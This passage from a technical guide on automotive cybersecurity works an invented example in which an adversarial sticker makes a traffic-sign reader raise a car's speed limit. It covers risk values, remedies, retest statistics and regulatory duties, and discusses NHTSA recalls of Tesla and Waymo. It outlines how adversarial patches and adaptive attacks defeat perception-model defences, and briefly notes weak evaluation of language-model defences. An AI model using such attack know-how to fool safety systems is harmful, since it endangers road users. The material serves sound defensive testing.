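Here *I* is the weight for impact and *F* the weight for feasibility, and both take the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, from the lowest level to the highest. These weights reproduce the combinations that Mairaj ud din and Ahmed calculated, but those combinations don't include moderate or major impact, so analysts should check the weights against their own copy of the standard.

The table gives the matrix that Merola and colleagues reproduce, with the formula's result in brackets where it differs.

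| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 (1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.25) | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 (2.5) | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the risk value must be a whole number, analysts have to round fractions. Rounding down gives the same values as the matrix except for severe impact with very low feasibility. In that case the formula multiplies by zero, so a potentially fatal attack gets the same value as a harmless one. The matrix is the better choice for a function that can hurt people, particularly if the carmaker takes no action on risks with a value of 1.

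Rounding up would make three more cells differ from the matrix. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a risk value of 3 to a threat with major impact and low feasibility, where the example matrix gives 2. Either rounding up or a different matrix could explain this, so the report should include the matrix or formula the analysts used.

For the altered sign, both methods give a risk value of 1 using the first attacker's score and 4 using the follower's. The official rating is the follower's, so the risk value is 4. If the impact were severe, the matrix would give 2 for the first attacker and 5 for the follower.

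The risk value is only a rough guide to priority. A 3 can mean a severe impact with low feasibility or a moderate impact with high feasibility, and most people would want to fix the first sooner. Merola and colleagues criticise this loss of detail and propose a continuous scale that also shows the uncertainty. Analysts can also differ by a point. The method in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) gave a Bluetooth spoofing attack a 3, whereas the standard's example gives it a 4.

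UN Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer's processes to ensure that it mitigates, "within a reasonable timeframe", threats and vulnerabilities that need a response (paragraph 7.2.2.3 in the Official Journal text). The regulation doesn't set a deadline for each risk value, so the manufacturer has to set its own.

A remedy lowers the risk value only if it changes the feasibility or impact rating. For the altered sign, reducing the feasibility to low would lower the value from 4 to 2, while reducing the impact to moderate instead would lower it to 3. Halving the attack's success rate would leave it at 4.

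### Avoid, reduce, share or retain

The standard gives the carmaker four options for treating a risk, and it can combine them.

- Avoid: remove the source of the risk. The carmaker could stop the cruise control from following the sign reader at all.
- Reduce: make the attack harder or its consequences less serious. Most of the remedies below do this.
- Share: divide the risk with somebody else, through a contract or insurance. This can cover the carmaker's losses, but the pedestrian is in just as much danger.
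- Retain: accept the risk.

A decision to reduce a risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, a requirement that later engineering work has to meet. A decision to share or retain the risk leads to a cybersecurity claim, according to Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues. Breier and Hou describe the claim more narrowly for retained risks, as necessary when the decision is based on assumptions. The difference hardly matters for adversarial findings, because any decision to retain the risk involves assumptions about what attackers will do.

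The claim should give the risk value, the assumptions, the reason for not reducing the risk further, the name of the person who accepts the risk, and an end date. It also needs a way to detect when an assumption stops being true. The reason matters for approval because Regulation 155 requires "proportionate" mitigations for the risks a manufacturer has identified. A carmaker that retains a risk rated 4 will need a better argument than one that retains a risk rated 1.

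For the invented sign reader, the claim might read:

> Cars without a data connection will keep software 4.2.0 until a workshop updates them. The carmaker retains a risk of 4 for these cars until 31 March 2027, because it cannot update them remotely. It assumes that nobody is distributing finished stickers, and the monitoring team checks this every week. The head of vehicle safety accepted the risk on 5 October 2026.

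If the monitoring team finds stickers on sale in November, the carmaker has to reconsider the decision at once.

### Remedies that change the model or its input

The usual remedy for a learned component is adversarial training, retraining the model on altered images labelled with the correct answers. Engineers can also filter each image before it reaches the model, or add a detector for signs of an attack.

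*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these remedies on two tasks. The first is finding stop signs with a widely used image model. The second is estimating the distance to the car in front from recorded video, using the model behind OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

The stop-sign results show why the choice of training images matters. The scores in the table reflect both missed signs and false detections, and a perfect score is 100%.

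| Disturbance | No defence | Retrained on sticker-type images only | Retrained on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 55.1% | 90.6% |
| Simple digital attack | 72.7% | 40.8% | 88.6% |
| More elaborate digital attack | 95.1% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| Sticker-type attack | 89.0% | Not reported | 82.0% |

Retraining on sticker-type images alone made the model worse at handling the three other disturbances. Retraining on the mix gave more even results, and Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend it. But the mix also lowered the score for sticker-type attacks, which are the most like the altered speed-limit sign, even though the retrained model missed fewer of those signs (11% instead of 16%). The comparison is approximate because the test images may have differed. The model had to find only one kind of sign, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistaking one number for another.

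In the distance task, the strongest attack made the model misjudge the distance to the car in front by an average of 34.45 metres when that car was less than 20 metres away. The table gives the average error under that attack at short and long range. A negative error means the model judged the car to be closer than it was.

| Defence | Up to 20 m away | 60 to 80 m away | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
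| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | None |
| Blur filter | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | About 20 ms |
| Random changes to the image | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | About 20 ms |
| Retraining on a mix | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | None |
| Repair by an image-generating model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1 to 2 seconds |

Random changes to the image nearly solved the problem at short range but made it worse at long range, where a car could brake for no reason. The repair method took 1 to 2 seconds per image. A car at 80 km/h travels 22 to 44 metres in that time, which is most of the distance over which the system can read a sign.

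Retraining looks best in this table, but it may have had a side effect. With random noise and a car 60 to 80 metres ahead, the retrained model's average error was −43.04 metres, compared with 0.14 before retraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that retraining improved short-range results at the expense of long-range ones. That conclusion depends heavily on a single figure, since the retrained model's errors at the same range were below 1.5 metres under all three deliberate attacks. A carmaker would still need to investigate such a result before releasing the model.

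The tests also appear to have used altered images made before the defences were in place, so they don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who knew about them. The retest would need to measure that.

The same doubt applies to detectors. *AD²* presents one for driving models and reports promising results, but only against attackers unaware of the detector. The driving system also needs a useful way to respond when a detector raises an alarm. *AD²* suggests switching to a simpler backup controller but leaves this to future work.

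Mairaj ud din and Ahmed suggest adjusting the risk value for detection, which reduces the value of a crude attack from 5 to 1.01, while their stealthy attack stays at 4.91. This adjustment is useful for comparing attacks, but it treats an alarm as if it had stopped the attack, so it would be misleading for a car that logs the alarm and still accelerates.

False alarms are another drawback. If a detector wrongly reported 1% of unaltered signs, a driver who passed 50 signs a day would get a false alarm about every two days and might soon ignore all its alarms.

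### Remedies outside the model

The other remedies are meant to prevent harm when the model is wrong. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested several of them in simulation, again with OpenPilot, in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). They fed the system errors of the size that earlier studies had measured, rather than creating real adversarial patches. These errors made it misjudge the distance to the car ahead, the curve of its own path, or both.

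They ran 360 simulations of each configuration, covering six traffic situations at 50 mph. With no protection, every run with an attack ended in an accident. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, 10 of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The table gives the share of accidents that each kind of protection prevented.

| Protection | Wrong distance | Wrong path | Both |
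|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone, reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking that uses the manipulated input | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with an independent input | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Machine-learning backup | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

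(The outcomes reported for the driver alone with a wrong distance add up to only 92%, so the 40% is approximate.)

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a wrong distance when it had its own source of data, but only about a fifth of them when it relied on the manipulated data. Similarly, checking the sign reader against a second reading from the same camera adds little, because the sticker can fool both. A map is a better check because a sticker on the sign doesn't change the map.

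A map check can also fail, because the map may be out of date, have no speed limit for a road, or lack the temporary limit at roadworks. If the car always uses the lower of the two limits, an attacker can't easily make it speed up but can still make it slow down. The map may also not be fully independent of the cameras. If its provider updates speed limits from the camera readings of customers' cars, enough misreadings of one altered sign could put the false limit on the map.

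OpenPilot limits how hard the software can accelerate or brake, and Chen, Xiao and colleagues reproduced this with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². At that rate, a car can still go from 50 to 80 km/h in about four seconds, so the limit would make the response to a misread sign less abrupt but wouldn't prevent it. Rejecting any sudden change in the sign reading from 50 to 80 would help more, but the system would still accept a false 60 and would sometimes reject a genuine sign.

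Protective functions can also interfere with each other. When both errors occurred together, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, more than any combination did. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver and stopped them from steering back into the lane. But the rate was lowest, at 38.3%, when they combined the driver with the command limits and left out emergency braking, so the limits may have caused part of the problem. A carmaker that adds two protections should test them together.

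A driver warning is cheap, but it works only if the driver reacts in time. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in 2.5 seconds. A simulated driver with a one-second reaction time prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by a wrong path, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds. The simulated driver also noticed whenever the car went more than 10% over the speed limit, but a real driver who has missed the sign may see only the false limit on the dashboard.

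The carmaker can narrow the operational design domain by switching the function off where a mistake would do the most harm, such as in towns. Customers then lose a feature they may have paid for, and the car must locate itself reliably. The restriction must also match the conditions in which the attack worked. For example, disabling the sign reader at night would not help against a sticker that works in daylight.

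**Monitoring in the field.** Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting drivers' privacy. Monitoring can protect later cars from an altered sign, though not the first one that meets it. Because a sign reader records a false limit as an ordinary reading, monitoring also needs some indication that the reading was wrong, which a map check provides. If many cars report a mismatch at the same place, either somebody has altered the sign or the map is out of date, and the carmaker can send someone to look.

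The simulation results should not be applied directly to the sign reader, because they come from one system with a rule-based driver and none of the attacks involved a speed limit. They do support choosing a protection that doesn't depend on the manipulated input. In the invented example, the carmaker therefore chooses two remedies for version 4.3.0. The supplier retrains the model on a mix of altered signs, and the carmaker adds a map check that rejects any camera reading higher than the limit on the map. On roads where the map has no limit, only the retraining protects the car.

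### The remedy record

The remedy record should let an engineer who joins the project later understand what changed and why. The cause often needs the most careful wording because, with a learned component, engineers usually know how a wrong output reached the rest of the car but can only suspect why the model produced it. The record should therefore keep known and suspected causes separate.

All the entries in this example are invented.

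| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding and risk value | Altered sign raises the speed limit; major impact, high feasibility, risk value 4 |
| Decision | Reduce; retain temporarily for cars without a data connection |
| Known cause | Version 4.2.0 passes the camera's limit to the cruise control without comparing it with another source |
| Suspected cause | Too few damaged or partly covered signs in the training data; the supplier has not confirmed this |
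| Change | Model retrained on a mix of altered signs; new check against the map |
| Versions | Before: 4.2.0; after: 4.3.0; checksums of both models in the annex |
| Owner | One named engineer at the carmaker; a named contact at the supplier |
| Deadline | Release of 4.3.0 by 31 January 2027 |
| Interim protection | Connected cars ask the driver to confirm before they adopt a higher limit |
| Affected vehicles | All cars with 4.2.0 in the EU variant; the carmaker treats earlier versions as affected until testers have tried them |
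| Side effects to check | Unaltered signs misread or missed; results at long range, in rain and at night; temporary limits rejected; delay before the car adopts a limit; conflicts with the driver's inputs |
| Remaining gaps | Roads with no limit on the map; outdated maps; attacks that lower the limit |
| Proof that it works | Left open until the retest |

The interim protection needs its own entry because a retrained model may not be ready for months. It also needs an end date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

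The list of side effects to check should depend on the remedy. Retraining can make the model worse at something it used to do well, so the list covers unaltered signs and conditions unrelated to the attack. The map check can reject a correct reading, so the list also includes temporary speed limits.

### When the authority has to be involved

A new software version doesn't automatically need a new approval. The manufacturer must notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity performance or the documents behind the approval (paragraph 8 of Regulation 155). The authority may then decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle. Otherwise it can assess the change and extend the approval to cover the changed vehicle.

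The carmaker should give notice of version 4.3.0 even if it considers the change an improvement, because the map check is a new mitigation and the approval documents must list mitigations. Retraining alone is a harder case because it leaves the architecture and the documents' description of the system unchanged but can alter how the car responds to an attack. Since this finding led to the retraining, the carmaker could hardly argue that cybersecurity performance was unaffected.

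If the map check uses a map already in the car, the vehicle type probably stays the same. If it needs a new server connection, it may change the external interfaces, which are part of the definition of a vehicle type. The carmaker should then ask the authority whether an extension is enough.

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates in general, requires the manufacturer to have a certified software update management system, a set of processes for planning, documenting and delivering updates safely. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine and record which systems it affects, whether any of them have type approval, and whether those systems will still comply. If the update affects compliance, the manufacturer must contact the approval authority before releasing it.

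For the sign reader, this check may lead to an approval unrelated to cybersecurity. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit and has its own approval tests. If the sign reader supplies that system, the carmaker must also establish that version 4.3.0 still meets those requirements. A map check that rejects genuine signs too often could stop an attack but cause the car to fail the speed assistance tests.

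A May 2026 proposal would require the same authority to issue both the type approval and the certificate for the corresponding management system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026). The proposal was still under informal review, but carmakers that deal with more than one approval authority should watch it.

### Dividing the work with the supplier

The supplier usually has the training data and the tools to retrain the sign reader, while the carmaker controls the map, the cruise control and the update system, so neither can complete version 4.3.0 alone. For example, the supplier could deliver a model that meets its own specification but reports speed limits slightly later than before, so that the map check compares them with the wrong stretch of road.

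According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and it must pass security requirements on to the suppliers that could introduce a risk. The manufacturer should therefore own the remedy record, even if the supplier does most of the work. The contract can require the supplier to investigate the cause, deliver a corrected model by a certain date, and report any loss of performance.

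The contract should also specify which of the testers' images the supplier may use for retraining. Using all of them would give the supplier the largest training set, but would leave the testers with no unseen stickers of their own for the retest.

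## Retesting and closing a finding

A retest checks whether a remedy removed a weakness, made it harder to exploit, or only stopped the attack the testers had already found. The remedy for the invented sign reader is software version 4.3.0, which combines a retrained model with a check against the map. The retest results are also invented.

The testers proceed in this order:

1. Confirm that the test car runs the corrected version.
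2. Reproduce the original failure on the old version.
3. Replay the original attack, unchanged, on the corrected version.
4. Try variants of the attack.
5. Run an adaptive retest, which means attacking the corrected version anew with knowledge of the correction.
6. Check the function's ordinary performance and the functions connected to it.
7. Decide on the status of the finding.

A team short of time will be tempted to go straight from the replay to deciding whether to close the finding. The replay takes little work because the sticker and the procedure already exist, and "it no longer works" is easy to explain. In the example, testers who did this would have closed the finding while an attacker could still exploit the vulnerability.

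### The installed version and the original failure

The testers should read the version number and the model's checksum from the control unit, because a server may list an update as delivered when the car never finished installing it. They also need to confirm that every part of the remedy is active. The map check could easily be inactive on a private test track, because a commercial map is unlikely to include the track's speed limits. Without those limits, the check does nothing, and the retest would measure only the retraining. In the example, the testers therefore add the track and its correct limits to the car's map before the replay.

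They then try the original sticker on version 4.2.0 again. If it no longer fools the old software, its failure on the new software doesn't show that the fix works, because the sticker may have faded or the light may have changed. Light is a concern because the sticker worked only once in ten runs in two of the six original sessions, so uncorrected software could pass a retest on days like those. Testers can best guard against this by keeping one control unit on each version and swapping the units within every session, so that both versions run in similar light.

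Retesting the old version takes few extra runs. If the sticker still works 35% of the time, seven independent runs on that version have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. But the carmaker has to set aside a control unit with version 4.2.0 in advance, since a car's update system may refuse to install older software.

### What 60 failed replays prove

For the replay, the testers use the same sticker, speeds and success criterion as before, again in six sessions of ten runs. The attack succeeds in 0 of 60 runs. Its true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that works 1% of the time would fail 60 times in a row more often than not. But the testers can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

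If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 runs, the bound is 4.9%. (The Wilson formula gives about 6% for the same result because it calculates a two-sided interval, so the report should name the formula.)

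Runs in the same session tend to have the same outcome. With the original correlation of 0.2, the 60 runs provide only as much information as about 21 independent runs, which raises the bound to about 13%. The testers can't estimate the correlation from the replay, because there is no variation between sessions to measure when every run fails. They have to use the figure from the original test and say so.

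Proving a much lower rate is expensive. Solving the same equation for *n* gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show that an attack's success rate is below 1%, the testers need 299 independent runs in which it never succeeds. If they test in sessions of ten and results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, they need about 840 runs over 84 sessions, which few carmakers would pay for. They could do hundreds of runs on a bench instead, but without real glare or a moving car.

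The replay still shows that the remedy works against this sticker. Even after allowing for similar runs within sessions, the sticker's success rate was between 19% and 56% on the old version and is probably no higher than 13% on the new one. It isn't yet clear which part of the remedy works, so the testers should log what the camera function read as well as what the car did. If the camera still misreads the sign and the map check discards the result, the retraining may have achieved nothing, leaving the car as exposed as before wherever the map has no speed limit.

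### Why a replay alone misleads

The 4.9% bound applies to only one sticker. An attacker can use a different one, and has good reason to once the carmaker releases an update against the first.

The retrained model may also have learned to cope with that particular sticker. This is most likely if the supplier retrained it on the testers' images, so the carmaker should hold some of the stickers back. The later version of the 2018 paper *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* includes a completed evaluation checklist with the same precaution for research, that testers should not rely only on attacks the developers used in training.

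*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar mistake in research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Developers changed their defences in ways that interfered with the known attacks, but evaluators kept using those attacks with the same settings. A defence could therefore seem to protect the data when the evaluators had only failed to find its weakness. Replaying the original attack carries the same risk because the attack stays fixed while the system changes.

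Testing variants of the attack is an inexpensive way to check whether the fix works against more than the original sticker. The testers can change the sticker's size or position, put it on a sign with a different speed limit, or try the stickers they held back from the supplier. They can do most of this on the bench and take only the promising variants to the track. If a small change makes the attack work again, the supplier has corrected the model's response to one sticker but not to that type of attack. If every variant fails, the testers have better evidence for the fix than they got from replaying the original attack, but they have still tried only attacks designed for the old version.

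### Lessons from broken defences

Researchers learned to use adaptive attacks because defences repeatedly failed against them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the early cases. Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed methods of detecting altered inputs. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. They found that seven only made the model's gradient hard to use, and they got past all seven.

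Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such experiences into a checklist of common mistakes. Its advice includes stating exactly what the attacker can do, using adaptive attacks and a diverse set of others, checking that each attack has run long enough, and reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs. They do not present the checklist as a standard to pass. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy them all.

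The completed checklist in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, for example, covers adaptive attacks in one line that names three of them. A reader can't tell from this how hard anyone tried to break the defence. A carmaker that receives a similar list from a supplier should ask for the record of effort behind each entry.

A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) re-examined 13 published defences. Adaptive evaluation had become normal by then, and the developers of these defences had attempted it themselves, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13. They read each paper for reasons why the defence might still fail, tested those ideas, and then designed an attack for that defence. They chose the 13 partly to teach different lessons, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails, but it shows that testers can report an "adaptive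 attack" without having searched thoroughly.

Tramèr and colleagues also say that some versions of the techniques behind these defences might make a model more robust, but that a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive evaluation. The same applies to the retraining in version 4.3.0, which may help even if an attacker can still defeat it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this work testers can automate. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each needs tuning to a particular defence. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) mentions a 2021 tool by Yao and colleagues that automates part of their design. Such a tool could save testers time, but if it finds nothing, a person still has to consider how this particular remedy might fail.

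### Adaptive evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The recent paper *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks defeat new defences. It lists adversarial training as one of the few defences to have survived, but notes that the protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and that the training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper reports that no current defence combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to work with large models.

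The results for patches are closer to the sign reader's case. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* finds that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though some hold up much better than others. PAD, the defence that tended to mistake people for patches in physical tests, was among the more resistant. The paper attributes this to PAD's complexity, which makes attacks against it hard to optimise. That is a reason for caution, because several of the defences broken in 2018 had also seemed strong until somebody found a better way to search for attacks.

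There is less evidence about attackers who see only a model's outputs. According to *Dashed Line Defense*, most successful adaptive attacks assume full access to the model, and adaptive attacks without that access are "largely underexplored". The attacker in the sign reader's scope has a purchased camera unit and no inside documents, so the shortage of published attacks doesn't show that such an attacker would fail.

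For voice assistants, evaluation of defences may even have become less rigorous. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that most defences for language models are no longer evaluated against strong adaptive attacks, and that a comprehensive evaluation should include human attackers.

### The adaptive retest of the sign reader

Following the approach of Tramèr and colleagues, the testers first write down two reasons why version 4.3.0 might still fail. The retraining may protect only against stickers similar to those in the training images, and the map check can't help where the map has no speed limit. The testers therefore develop a new sticker using a camera unit with version 4.3.0, and test it on a stretch of track they have removed from the car's map.

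The new sticker makes the car accept a higher limit in 9 of 60 runs, or 15%. The Wilson interval is about 8% to 26% if the runs are independent. If they are as correlated as before, it widens to roughly 5% to 35%, which overlaps the original attack's 19% to 56%. The fall from 35% to 15% could therefore be partly chance. The two rates also come from different stickers, and a longer search might have produced a more effective one.

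The testers knew about the map check from the remedy record, which the attacker defined in the scope can't read. An outsider could probably discover the weakness too, because the owner of an updated car could notice that it behaves differently on roads without a mapped limit.

Testers could always continue adaptive retesting for another week, so the carmaker can limit it by setting the amount of effort in advance. A reasonable minimum is the effort that went into the original attack, because a shorter search could fail even if the system is no stronger than before.

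### Ordinary performance and neighbouring functions

A remedy that stops an attack can make the car perform worse on ordinary roads, so the testers show both versions the same 2,000 unaltered signs. Version 4.2.0 reads 1,972 correctly (98.6%) and version 4.3.0 reads 1,958 (97.9%). This fall of 0.7 percentage points is acceptable because the carmaker had decided beforehand to allow a fall of up to one point.

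The number of signs that the function fails to read correctly has risen by half, from 28 to 42. The true fall in accuracy could also be larger than the measured one. Even in the most favourable case, where version 4.3.0 fails on every sign that version 4.2.0 failed on, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.3 to 1.1 points. The carmaker should therefore say whether its limit applies to the measured fall or to the upper end of the interval. In the example it applies to the measured fall, and version 4.3.0 would have failed if it had applied to the upper end.

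The testers should also sort the 42 errors by their effect. A missed sign leaves the old speed limit in force, while a wrong higher limit makes the car speed up even without an attacker. If most of the new errors are wrong higher limits, the safety team has a new problem even though the total number of errors is acceptable. The testers should also count correct camera readings that the map check rejects, such as a higher temporary limit at a diversion, because a test of the camera alone doesn't reveal them.

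Neighbouring functions are those that share the camera, the model or the map with the sign reader, or that use its output. If the same model also recognises stop signs, retraining it on altered speed-limit signs might affect how it recognises those too. Intelligent speed assistance receives the same speed limit, and its warnings could come late because of a delay that hardly matters to cruise control. The testers can usually repeat the tests that each function passed before the change, and don't need an adversarial test for each one. They can add a few runs of the attack that makes the sign reader output a lower limit, because retraining could have made that attack easier.

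### Why the risk value stays at 4

A follower can place the new sticker as easily as the old one, but now has to find a road with no limit on the map. The analysts could therefore argue for a higher window of opportunity score, but even the highest score for that factor leaves the feasibility high. The impact is still major, so the risk value is still 4.

With version 4.3.0, the original sticker no longer works in the tests, and the new one works less often than the original did. The map check should also protect the car on roads where the map has the correct limit. These improvements don't change the risk value, because neither of its two ratings measures how often an attack succeeds. A manager who looks only at that value would wrongly conclude that the version achieved nothing.

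The fall from 35% to 15% is a substantial improvement for a driver targeted on a single journey. It matters less if the attacker doesn't care which car is affected. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs seven passing cars of the right type at 35% and 19 at 15%. On a busy road, the 12 additional cars may pass within minutes, although busy roads are also more likely to have a limit on the map.

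For this reason, the report should keep the risk value at 4 and give the success rate and the affected roads beside it. If every fall in the success rate lowered the risk value, a carmaker could get a finding below its threshold for action while a stranger with a finished sticker could still make cars speed up.

To lower the risk value, the carmaker would have to reduce the attack's feasibility or impact. It could, for example, stop the cruise control from raising the speed based on a camera reading alone when the map has no speed limit for the road. That would remove the attack path the testers used, but drivers would have to set higher speeds themselves on those roads. The change would also require a new software version and another retest.

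### The status of a finding

"Closed" is the status most likely to cause confusion, because an engineer may use it when the new software is ready, and a manager may take it to mean that the danger is over. The definitions below tie each status to evidence so that everyone means the same thing by it.

| Status | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The testers found no attack that works on the corrected version more often than a limit fixed in advance | Results of all the retest steps; an upper bound below the limit; an adaptive search at least as long as the original one; side effects within their limits |
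| Reduced | An attack still works, but less often, in fewer conditions or with more effort | Results before and after the remedy, including the attack that still works; new ratings |
| Accepted | A named person has accepted the remaining risk | Risk value, assumptions, reason, end date, and a way to notice when an assumption stops being true |
| Open | The carmaker has no remedy, or the retest found no improvement | The original finding, an owner, a deadline and any interim protection |
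| Not retested | A remedy exists, but nobody has completed a retest | The corrected version and the date of the planned retest |

The sign reader's finding is reduced, because the adaptive retest found an attack that still works. A team that stopped after the replay could at most report the finding as "not retested", with the replay result attached. For a release decision, "not retested" should count as "open", because there is not yet enough evidence that the remedy works.

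When a retest result is "reduced", some risk remains. Someone with the authority to decide must either accept that risk or order another remedy, and the report should give a deadline for the decision.

The status also has to refer to a software version, because a single status for the whole fleet would hide differences between cars. In the example, the finding is reduced for cars with version 4.3.0. It is accepted until 31 March 2027 for cars without a data connection, which keep version 4.2.0 for now. It is still open for connected cars that haven't yet installed the update, with the driver's confirmation as interim protection.

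### Two remedies that regulators questioned

Two recalls in the United States show how a remedy for driving software can come into doubt after its release. Neither involved an attack.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering and requires constant driver supervision. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its remedy was a five-part software update that included larger warnings, closer monitoring of the driver after Autopilot is switched on, and a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.

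NHTSA closed its investigation into Autopilot because of the recall, according to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, and at the same time opened a query into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) dates the query to 25 April 2024 and attributes it to crashes after the update and to preliminary tests of updated cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, goes into more detail:

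- NHTSA had counted 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed. Nine hit something in their path, six lost grip or control, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the steering but not the cruise control.
- With the cabin camera covered, its testers could not identify a difference in when the warnings to the driver began before and after the update.
- One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on and off, was optional. Cars that received the update on the road had it turned off by default, and a driver could change the setting while driving.

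The 20 crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, since some crashes would be likely among two million cars even if the remedy had prevented many others. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the distance driven with Autopilot before and after the update, to compare crash rates. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. A carmaker that sets such a prediction before release can compare it with the later figures.

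The comparison with the camera covered is stronger evidence, though it concerns only one condition and one part of the remedy. Like trying the sticker on both versions of the sign reader, it compares the old and new software under the same condition.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the remedy works. No closing report on the query appears to be public, so the query may still be open.

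In the other case, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

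Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The report says the update followed "successful validation" but does not describe the tests. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and stated that no collisions had resulted.

The incidents continued. A spokesperson for the school district in Austin, Texas, said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district's count had reached 23 by late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

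Some of the later incidents may have had another cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting how the car's own software handles obstructing buses wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

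Whether a finding is closed can depend on which incidents are counted. In its recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations that it linked to the software fault, while the school district counted every time a Waymo car illegally passed a bus. A company could remove the fault completely and its cars could still pass buses illegally for other reasons. The sign reader's success criterion avoids this problem because it is whether the car accepts a false limit, whatever the cause in the software.

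On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the adequacy of Waymo's remedy, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix on 17 November 2025. The unequal periods weaken that comparison, since the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it was almost a year. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the cars now always stop, because a citation requires somebody to notice and report the incident. NHTSA still listed the query as open in early December 2026.

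### Events that reopen a finding

A closed or reduced finding should stay in the report with a list of events that would reopen it. When one of these events occurs, the carmaker should add a new dated status and keep the old one, so an investigator can later see what the carmaker believed at the time.

Both recalls suggest entries for the list. The Waymo fault appeared when the company changed a different function, so a change outside the sign reader can be a reason for retesting it. Tesla altered the sensitivity of one part of its remedy, and NHTSA decided to examine that change separately. A retest result doesn't automatically apply after the manufacturer adjusts the remedy.

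Another query that NHTSA opened in October 2026 followed five complaints that the rear-view image still froze in Ford Maverick pickups after a software update meant to correct it. A remedy can also work on the vehicles that receive it but miss others with the same weakness. A query opened the same month concerns battery-pack recalls that manufacturers repeatedly had to extend to more vehicles. Volvo Trucks' recall, for instance, grew from 13 vehicles in February 2025 to 174 by July.

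Not every event calls for a complete retest. The table gives a sensible minimum for the sign reader.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, or a new camera | The whole retest |
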